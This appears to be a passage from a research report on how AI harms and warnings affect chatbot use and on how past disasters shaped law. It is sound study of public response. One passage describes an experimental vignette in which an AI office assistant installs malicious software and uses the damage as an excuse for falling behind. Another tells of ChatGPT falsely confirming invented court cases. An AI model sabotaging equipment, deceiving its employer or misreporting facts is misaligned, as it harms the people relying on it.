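Claude later lost part of this gain but remained far bigger than it had been in January. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the web traffic that chatbots send to other sites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 percent in April. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that by August Claude's American app had fewer daily users than in June.

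Most Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 were still subscribed six months later, according to YipitData's analysis of email receipts. The share was 80.4 percent among those who had paid only for ChatGPT and 72.5 percent among those who had also been paying for Claude. People who already had a substitute were more likely to drop ChatGPT, perhaps just to avoid paying twice.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott a "rounding error" for OpenAI, since losing even 10 million users would mean losing about 1 percent of the total. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May. The boycott mattered much more to Anthropic, which started from a small base.

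### Lawyers keep citing cases that don't exist

Lawyers have better reasons than most people to be careful with chatbots, because they answer to judges and their opponents check their work. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a false confirmation. The story made headlines around the world, giving the profession an unusually clear warning.

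Lawyers kept using AI. In the American Bar Association's annual technology survey, the share who used it rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. Fake citations also kept turning up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions since 2023 that deal with material invented by AI. It had about 500 entries by early November 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. Charlotin has said that new cases went from a few a month to a few a day.

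This growth doesn't prove that lawyers ignored the warning. More than half of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and many had probably never heard of the New York fine. Judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented citations, so they catch more. Wider use of AI also adds cases. If three times as many lawyers use AI and each is half as likely as before to file a fake citation, the number of cases still rises by 50 percent.

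Firms have generally responded by adding checks. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers, two of them from Morgan & Morgan, a large American injury firm. One of those two had used the firm's own AI tool, which invented eight cases. The firm kept the tool, but warned its lawyers that they could be fired over fake citations and made them acknowledge the risk before using it. This is reasonable, because looking up a citation takes minutes and the software can save hours. The same thinking may explain why so few courts have banned AI. A federal appeals court in New Orleans considered making lawyers certify that they had checked any AI-written text, but dropped the idea in 2024.

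A lawyer in a hurry can still skip checking the citations, and will usually get away with it if they are real. Each success makes the next check feel less necessary. Occasional fines for other lawyers may not outweigh that daily experience.

### Benefit agencies stopped late

People who depend on welfare payments can't switch to another government, so their reactions hardly affect whether an agency keeps a system. Officials decide that, and they may be defending their own earlier decisions.

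From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay large sums, often over small errors in paperwork, and many families lost their homes or fell deep into debt. The model was used to select people for checks, but strict laws and harsh officials caused much of the harm.

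The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in 2017, and journalists uncovered more from 2018. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. But the agency that pays student grants kept using a similar algorithm to choose students for fraud checks until 2023, more than two years after the resignation. That year, journalists found that the students the agency accused were overwhelmingly from migrant backgrounds. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

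Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but used no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would then treat benefits they had claimed honestly as an overpayment.

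Complaints about the scheme filled the Australian press by January 2017, but the government kept it for almost three more years. In November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case, the government stopped relying on averaged income alone, and it did not bring that method back. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. Ministers had counted on the scheme to save a lot of money, which gave them a reason to doubt the complaints. They changed their position because of the legal advice and the court case, not because of new information about the people the scheme hurt.

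### Police face recognition stopped and resumed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture from a shop's camera. The New York Times reported the case that June. It was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a false face recognition match.

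Two weeks before that report, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software, Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until there was a national law, and IBM left the business. The companies were responding to the protests over the murder of George Floyd and to several years of research showing that such software made more mistakes with darker faces. They were not reacting to public knowledge of the wrongful arrest, which had not yet been reported.

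Detroit police never stopped using face recognition. In 2023 they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. In 2024 the city settled with Williams and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

Some governments banned police use of facial recognition and later allowed it again. New Orleans prohibited it in December 2020 and permitted it for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia barred most local police from using it in 2021 and let them resume, under new rules, a year later. Violent crime had risen in the meantime, and police argued that they needed the tool. Many voters were worried about murders, while only a small group of people faced much risk of a false arrest. Even after the reversals, police faced some limits that had not existed before 2020, so the wrongful arrests changed how they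 used the software more than whether they used it.

### New laws and safeguards

Lawmakers have moved faster on fake sexual images than on most other AI harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the strongest demands for legislation followed incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes. Many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response, even though the company responsible was known. Perhaps people call for a new law when they have nobody to complain to, or the pattern may just reflect which stories journalists follow up.

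Much of the law that applied to Grok's images was written before the scandal. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours. Britain had passed a law against creating such images in 2025, and ministers brought it into force within weeks of the Grok scandal. The US Senate quickly passed a bill that would let victims sue, but it had already passed a version in 2024 that died in the House. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access by early February, after X promised better safeguards. These blocks are the clearest case of governments cutting off a chatbot because of a harm, and they lasted about three weeks at most.

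The suicide cases led companies to change their products before most laws required it. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and warnings about excessive use, and later the ban on open-ended chats. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT a month after the Raine lawsuit. It is hard to say how much the companies acted from conscience rather than fear of further lawsuits or laws. Character.AI announced its ban one day after two US senators introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.

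New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's also lets people who were harmed sue. Garcia had campaigned for the California law, and the governor signed it a year after she filed her lawsuit. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots were not likely to harm them. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors. The deaths had made both bills possible, but only the one that left the product available became law.

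Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits in early 2026, avoiding a public trial. States have since sued OpenAI over similar claims, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

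## What do experiments show about warnings and use?

Nobody knows how fast ChatGPT would have grown if no family had sued OpenAI. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a warning and comparing them with people who don't. In several such experiments on AI, the warnings usually lowered trust, and some also reduced people's stated intention to use AI. But most of these experiments ended with a questionnaire a few minutes later, and none measured whether people used AI less in the following weeks.

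### Warnings and trust

Many chatbots carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings would make people warier. They recruited 500 people online and showed everyone the same sample conversations about health. One group saw only the usual disclaimer, while the others first read a series of cards about specific risks. Trust in chatbots for health information was 0.45 standard deviations lower among people who had read the cards. If answers follow a bell curve, about two in three of them trusted chatbots less than the average person who saw only the disclaimer.

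The cards moved people away from chatbots and towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. That exception is awkward because the suicide lawsuits concern this kind of intimate conversation. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

People may distrust AI before anyone warns them. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read short news items about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science in the same fields. Trust was lower for the AI items by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

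Neither group read a warning, so these figures show how suspicious of AI people already were, not how they react to a harm. The paired items also differed in more than whether they involved AI. In dating, one group read about romance with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love, and a reader could easily find the first less appealing whatever they thought of AI in general. The gap was small in medicine even though mistakes there are the most dangerous, perhaps because people trust AI more where they expect more from it.

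### Warnings and plans

A warning can change people's beliefs about AI much more than their plans to use it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Others read that AI could save energy in buildings, and a control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the message about electricity use lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, but lowered their expected use of chatbots over the next six months by only 9 points. It had no significant effect on their plans to buy a paid subscription.

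The bad news didn't significantly change stated preferences for AI-enabled thermostats, fridges, security cameras or washing machines either, whereas the good news raised them for most of these products. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". Their chatbot result fits this conclusion poorly, since the bad news lowered expected use. The appliance result is also weak evidence for it, because the bad news was mostly about chatbots and search engines, while the good news was about saving energy at home.

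The largest change in plans was among managers. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of three two-minute videos. A video about AI replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI, and their willingness to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with a neutral video. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed in them.

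The managers' hiring plans also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, although worry about job losses might have led them to hire more people instead. The video therefore seems to have made them cautious about change in general. They answered straight after watching it. Taking AI away from a team that relies on it would be much harder than stating a plan to slow down in a survey, and nearly three quarters of the managers had said that their teams already used AI at least a few times a week.

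In a January 2020 experiment, reported in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked roughly 500 Americans with management experience whether imaginary companies should use AI for hiring and lending. Those who read an essay that called bias in AI unavoidable recommended AI less, by 0.28 standard deviations. They also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely, which gives one reason why managers react to warnings. An essay arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people had the opposite effect.

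Only one of these experiments compared what people said they would do with what they did, and far fewer people acted than said they would. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a gloomy statement by a fictional politician about AI and automation destroying jobs. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent in the control group, but it didn't make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign one, and about 3 percent did.

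The link to the petition came at the end of the survey, which must have reduced the number of signatures. Still, signing is free and takes a minute. If only about one in fourteen people who promise to sign actually do, there is some reason to doubt a manager's promise to slow down AI adoption too.

### Warnings and behaviour

The best record of real chatbot use comes from *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a small study without random assignment. It gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that checked each answer for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid its findings in the first week, then in the second week displayed a warning next to the answer and highlighted the suspect passages.

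Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the number of logged chatbot answers rose from 3,171 in the first week to 3,503 in the second. People challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 8.7 percent of flagged answers when they couldn't see the warnings and after 10.8 percent when they could. The difference was not statistically significant.

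These users had reasons to keep chatting, since the researchers had selected people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day and tied part of their second-week pay to rating the warnings. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much they would have used chatbots without the warnings. It is better evidence that people can become more aware of errors and still use chatbots much as before. Some even felt safer trusting any answer the tool hadn't flagged.

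A warning can help people even if it doesn't change how much they use AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a chatbot designed to change their views. Everyone had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot, so the warning could make them harder to persuade but could not stop them from using it.

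Information may also move people from one AI system to another. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which people made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. When the researchers displayed each system's accuracy, people avoided more of the bad ones but handed over decisions just as often. Outside the laboratory, many people who left ChatGPT during the QuitGPT campaign similarly seem to have moved to Claude.

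### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People may react more strongly to a mistake they see for themselves than to one they read about. The classic evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In most of its five experiments, people predicted business students' performance from their applications. Some first watched a statistical model make predictions, some watched a person, and some watched both or neither. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future predictions or to a person's.

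People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. A strong reaction to an early error can be reasonable, as in the self-driving example, but these people had also seen the person do worse, and many gave up money by choosing the person.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes one common explanation, that people want perfect predictions from an algorithm, so they have little patience with its mistakes. They may accept that a person has a bad day, but think a program that fails once will fail the same way every time.

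Later experiments have narrowed the finding. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Those people had not watched the algorithm fail, so the two results don't contradict each other. *Watch Me Improve* (2021), by Benedikt Berger and colleagues, supports this explanation. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, and relied less on the algorithm than on the human only after they had seen both make errors. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly learned from experience.

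In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that many more people chose to use a model when they could adjust its predictions, even if only slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* repeated that test and again found that adjustable predictions reduced the aversion. None of these experiments involved serious harm, however. A bad guess about a student's grades is much less serious than a death, and being able to make small adjustments might not reassure people as well after one.

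### When one AI's failure counts against the others

Algorithm aversion concerns the system that made the mistake, but a mistake can also affect how people judge other systems. Chiara Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, summarised in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). Participants read about either an AI or a person making a wrong decision in a government welfare programme. They generalised from the AI's failure to other AI systems more than from the person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference.

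Manoli and colleagues found something similar for deliberate wrongdoing. In their story, an office assistant installs malicious software on company equipment and uses the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human one, and the story lowered their moral opinion of other assistants of the same kind by about the same amount in both cases. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. This time, the misconduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

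The second comparison is a little unfair because most people know far more humans than AI systems. One story about a person sabotaging an office should hardly change their opinion of humanity, since they know many people who have never done so. Generalising from one AI system may be ordinary inference from a small sample.

Both sets of experiments measured opinions about invented events. Records of actual use look different. Waymo's rides, for example, grew tenfold over a period that included the Cruise accident. A familiar brand may protect a company from blame that people would place on "AI" in general, though this is a conjecture. Nick Beckstead worries that people draw only narrow lessons from a disaster. The experiments are still encouraging on this point, because they suggest that people may draw quite broad lessons about AI, at least when a survey asks for their opinion.

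### Why worry and use can part

Even a large fall in trust changes use only among people who were close to stopping. Suppose that willingness to use a chatbot follows a bell curve, and that each person uses it if their willingness is above some minimum. If the average person is *m* standard deviations above the minimum, the share who use it is

$$\text{share of users} = \Phi(m)$$

where Φ(*m*) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below *m*. A warning that lowers everyone's willingness by 0.45 standard deviations, the size of the drop in trust that Zhou and colleagues found, reduces the share to Φ(*m* − 0.45). The three groups below are invented.

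| Average person in the group | Users before the warning | Users after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the minimum (*m* = 2) | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| Exactly at the minimum (*m* = 0) | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Well below the minimum (*m* = −2) | 2.3% | 0.7% |

The same warning lowers use by about 17 percentage points in the undecided group but only 4 in the keen group. The reluctant group loses most of its users but had hardly any to begin with. This calculation assumes that all lost trust becomes lost willingness to use AI, which probably overstates the warning's effect.

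One possible reason people stay so far above the minimum is that the user gets the benefit while other people suffer much of the harm. For example, one person's share of chatbots' electricity use is tiny, while the chatbot's help is immediate. The results of Brodeur and colleagues fit this explanation, since beliefs changed much more than plans did and support for stricter regulation rose. Grok's growth during the scandal over fake nude images fits it too. But no experiment described here kept the harm the same and varied only who suffered it, so the explanation remains unproven. It also can't explain why people preferred chatbots for companionship after reading about risks to themselves.

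Employees may have little say in whether they use AI at work. Merritt and colleagues show that managers act as gatekeepers and that news about AI can change managers' plans. The researchers did not ask how many employees would stop using AI if they could, so it is a conjecture that employers keep reluctant workers using it. If the conjecture is right, a warning that reached managers could change use more than one that reached employees. Such a warning might be about legal risk, since Cowgill and colleagues found a fear of lawsuits.

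Competition, like an employer's order, could lead people to use chatbots they distrust. A student may use one because her classmates do, and a firm may adopt one for fear of falling behind a rival that has automated its customer service. Chatbots could then become a collective trap, as social media is for many students. None of these experiments varied what rivals were doing, so for chatbots this too is a conjecture.

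There is better evidence that people forgive a system they expect to improve. Cowgill and colleagues asked the managers in their study to imagine that engineers had spent six months working on the algorithm's bias. This raised the managers' recommendations to adopt it by up to 0.45 standard deviations, more than the critical essay had lowered them. It is less clear whether chatbot users assume, without being prompted, that the next version will be safer, though the assumption would be natural because AI companies release new versions so often.

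The effect of a warning can also fade. About two months after their survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect of the political statements on policy views. This is evidence that a single message wears off, but it doesn't test whether people become numb to a long series of them. Research on computer security has found that users learn to ignore warnings they see too often. In the study by Elangovan and colleagues, the extension flagged 44 percent of answers in the second week, and people usually carried on without questioning the answer. One week is too short to show whether their attention declined, so the idea that repeated news of AI harms numbs people is still a conjecture.

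### Aversion in the laboratory and growth outside it

Experiments can show aversion to algorithms that err while usage records show AI use rising, because the two measure different choices. Dietvorst's participants could switch to a human forecaster at no extra cost. Someone who wants help with a letter at midnight may have no human to ask, or may have to pay one. How the AI compares with the human alternative also matters when both are available. When Cowgill and colleagues showed managers that the existing human process was more biased than the AI, recommendations to adopt the AI rose by about 0.65 standard deviations.

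Chatbot users also have the control that reduced aversion in the 2018 experiments. They can rewrite a bad answer, ask again, or use the chatbot only for jobs where mistakes do little harm. They may also miss many mistakes. In the laboratory, people see exactly how wrong a prediction was, but an invented fact in a fluent chatbot answer looks like any other sentence. One participant in the *Safety Nudges* study, who already used chatbots every day, said the study's tool had shown that they "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought".

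Aversion to AI may also be holding use down without stopping its growth. Even when Erlei and colleagues gave participants full information about the systems on offer, they handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. But participants relied on AI too much when most systems were bad and they had no information about them. Total use may therefore rise or fall depending on whether excessive distrust of good systems or excessive trust in bad ones is more common.

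These differences can explain how the laboratory results and the usage records can both be right, but not how much use AI has lost to known harms. To measure that, a chatbot company could show a random sample of its users an accurate report of a serious harm and then track their use for several months. It would need to record what kinds of questions people asked as well as how many, because the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that medical questions might fall while intimate conversations continued.

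## When have disasters changed the law?

Some disasters have led lawmakers to change the rules for a whole technology within months. These laws often came from proposals written earlier for other reasons. Similar disasters have led different governments to respond in opposite ways.

### Three theories

The best-known definition of a focusing event comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time. A warning shot could meet all these conditions.

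Birkland expects attention to rise at once after a disaster, but what happens next depends on who is organised. Groups that want change can use the event to attack existing policy, while groups that benefit from that policy try to make the event look like a freak accident. After American earthquakes, engineers and seismologists were ready to press for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for victims. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland adds that governments can forget what they learned, so a law that follows a disaster may not last.

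John Kingdon's theory explains more about the content of the new law. He described three separate "streams" of problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts develop, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when the three come together, but most windows close before anyone uses them. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) stresses that the streams can move in any order. Attention can jump to a problem overnight, but experts may need years to make a proposal workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. People with a favourite proposal therefore often keep it ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon's theory implies that a law can follow quickly if its text already exists, and that the text may fit the disaster badly.

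The economist Anthony Downs described five stages in which public attention to a problem rises and fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. Experts worry about the problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that somebody can fix it. They gradually realise what a solution would require of them, they become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over. Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority and arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority. Chatbots that help most users and badly harm a few would fit that description.

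On Downs's account, supporters of a new law should act quickly, because its costs become clearer as public alarm fades. But he thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm almost always outlast it, and often continue to have some effect.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas they could compare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Much of the later activity was replacing existing organisations. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

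The 66 percent figure is rough. For areas that peaked in the 1940s, the "before" period covers less than seven years, which makes earlier activity look lower. An agency can also continue to exist while doing very little. Still, the results support Downs's claim that institutions outlast the attention that produced them.

### Two American drug laws

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol.

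Congress had been arguing over a new food and drug law since 1933. The deaths led it to pass one in June 1938, about eight months later. That speed fits Kingdon's theory, because most of the text was ready. But the most important rule for medicines, that companies must show the FDA a new drug is safe before selling it, was not in earlier drafts. Legislators added it because of the deaths.

The rule limited the harm from the next disaster in the United States. Companies sold the sedative thalidomide in dozens of countries from 1957, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations after their mothers took it. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The manufacturer had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and some American babies were harmed, but far fewer than in West Germany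 or Britain.

The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. At the time, Senator Estes Kefauver was trying to pass a drug bill that came out of hearings on high prices, and other senators had just weakened it. Less than three months after the article, President Kennedy signed a much stronger version. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them.

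Here, an existing proposal was attached to a new problem. Requiring proof that drugs work didn't address the danger of thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and the FDA could already keep dangerous drugs off the market. The rules on consent and testing dealt more directly with the thalidomide samples. Kefauver's main proposals for lowering prices did not survive.

West Germany had thousands of victims, but it didn't require companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it until it passed a new law in 1976. The United States mostly escaped the disaster, yet it acted fastest. The size of the disaster therefore can't explain how quickly countries changed their laws. The United States had a bill in Congress, a senator determined to pass it, and an agency that had just shown why drug regulators' powers mattered.

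### The same accident, different nuclear policies

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. France kept building reactors. Cost may explain much of the difference, as Downs would expect. Italy got around 5 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while France got about two thirds and would have had to replace most of its power supply if it gave up nuclear power.

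Germany closed its nuclear plants in response to the Fukushima disaster, and cost does not explain that decision. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Germany does not face large tsunamis and got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, but within days its government ordered the oldest reactors to shut. By the end of June parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

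Germany could move this fast because it had already decided to phase out nuclear power, in a 2002 law passed under a government of Social Democrats and Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, months before the accident. Fukushima led her to drop that extension, which was unpopular, and return to something close to the old timetable. The accident mattered a great deal, but it brought back a policy that decades of campaigning had prepared.

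AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records that Japan closed all its reactors and later reopened some. A government that supported nuclear power succeeded one that had promised to phase it out. But in 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry, with a more independent one. The new regulator remained in place after the return to nuclear power, and reactors had to meet its stricter safety standards before restarting.

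According to AI Impacts' account of the Three Mile Island accident, the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania reinforced a decline in American nuclear construction that had already begun. No company began building a new American nuclear plant for decades afterwards, but even before the accident, safety rules were becoming stricter and companies had cancelled many planned plants.

These national differences are consistent with Kingdon's theory, but so is almost any outcome. If a country acts, a researcher can say that the streams came together, and if it doesn't, that one was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether anyone can measure the streams precisely enough to avoid this problem. Researchers could test the theory more fairly by recording which proposals and political majorities existed before the disaster and predicting the response from those.

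### Did earlier outbreaks prepare countries for COVID-19?

In South Korea, a smaller disaster helped prepare the country for a larger one. In 2015 a traveller brought home MERS, a coronavirus disease. In the outbreak, 186 people caught it and 38 died. The government struggled to test people quickly and trace their contacts, and afterwards it changed the law to let regulators approve new tests rapidly during an outbreak. Regulators used that power to approve a COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases.

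South Korea's lesson was narrow but useful, because the next disaster closely resembled the last. The international response to earlier outbreaks was weaker. After SARS, another coronavirus disease, spread to many countries in 2003, governments strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). An Ebola outbreak that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and critics said the WHO had declared an emergency far too late. The outbreak led to many calls for better preparation but no new binding treaty.

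COVID-19 killed millions, but even a disaster of that size did not lead to thorough preparation. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and the United States did not take part. Governments also left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to an annex they would negotiate later.

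President Biden's advisers proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress provided only a small part of this. In late 2022, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Downs expected such bodies to outlast the public's attention, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration had left this one without staff, though it still formally existed.

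By autumn 2021, at least 26 states had responded to the pandemic by passing laws that limited the powers of public health officials, for example to close businesses or require masks. Supporters of these laws saw the closures and mask rules as the harm to prevent. A disaster can therefore lead quickly to new laws that leave a government with fewer ways to handle the next one.

Scientists and intelligence agencies also disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or came from animals. In 2023 AI Impacts found some efforts to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but no significant change in policy. In May 2025 President Trump restricted federal funding for such research, citing the possibility of a laboratory leak. The evidence still had not settled the question, but Trump, who believed the virus had leaked, had returned to office.

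### The disasters nobody remembers

People remember the 1937 deaths partly because a famous law followed them. The same poison has killed many people since, with much less effect on the law. Medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol killed hundreds of children in Bangladesh in the early 1990s, dozens in Haiti in 1996 and more than 100 people in Panama in 2006. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died after taking syrups made in India. India began requiring tests on cough syrups before export in 2023, but in October 2025 another contaminated syrup killed more than 20 children in India itself.

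Those deaths prompted some arrests, bans and new checks. But a historian looking for disasters that changed the law would probably choose 1937 and leave the others out. Any feature of the 1937 case would then seem to explain why the law changed, even if the omitted cases shared it. For example, many of the omitted poisonings also had a clear culprit.

AI Impacts lists 12 examples of warning signs from other industries and names a resulting policy for at least ten of them. This is weak evidence of how often disasters lead to policy, because AI Impacts defines a warning sign partly by the important policies that follow it. It also warns that it did not check whether some of its sources were representative.

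Its list also includes a case where distrust caused by one problem may have spread to an unrelated technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries, and governments stopped approving new crops. AI Impacts links this to mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification but had destroyed trust in food regulators. The link is plausible, but the first large shipments of modified soybeans also reached Europe in 1996, which could explain some of the opposition. Companies can apparently also suffer from a disaster they had no part in, as BMW may have after Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

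To avoid selecting only memorable successes, researchers can choose disasters by a rule that ignores what happened afterwards, then look up the response to each one. They have done this for mass shootings in the United States.

### What mass shootings did to gun laws

In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied shootings and state gun legislation over the 25 years to 2014. They counted shootings in which at least four people other than the attacker died, excluding those related to gangs or drugs. They also collected more than 20,000 gun bills, of which about 3,200 became law, and recorded whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions.

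They then compared changes in legislation in states that had just had a shooting with changes in the same years in states that had not. This accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Texas having more gun owners than Massachusetts, and for national trends. The method works if the exact timing of a shooting is unrelated to what legislators were about to do anyway, which seems reasonable.

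A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by 15 percent over the following year. The average state saw about 16 bills a year, so this meant two or three more. Mass shootings account for well under 1 percent of American gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide. Birkland's theory predicts this difference, since ordinary homicides are neither rare nor surprising to the public.

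The effect of shootings on enacted laws depended on the party in power. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The study found no significant effect on enacted laws when Democrats were in control, and no significant increase overall in laws tightening restrictions.

Republican legislators were not necessarily ignoring the deaths. People can sincerely draw opposite policy conclusions from the same shooting, and many of these legislators believe that an armed bystander could stop an attacker. After a gunman killed 23 people in a Texas restaurant in 1991, Suzanna Hupp, a survivor whose parents both died there, testified that she had left her gun in her car because state law did not let her carry it. Texas legalised carrying concealed handguns in 1995, too late to count in a study of the following year.

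The study probably understates some effects. It counts laws without weighing them, so a broad package such as the one New York passed in January 2013 counts the same as a minor amendment. It also misses a shooting's effects on other states, because it compares states with one another and treats a rise in all of them as a national trend. New York was responding to the shooting a month earlier at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where 20 children and six adults died.

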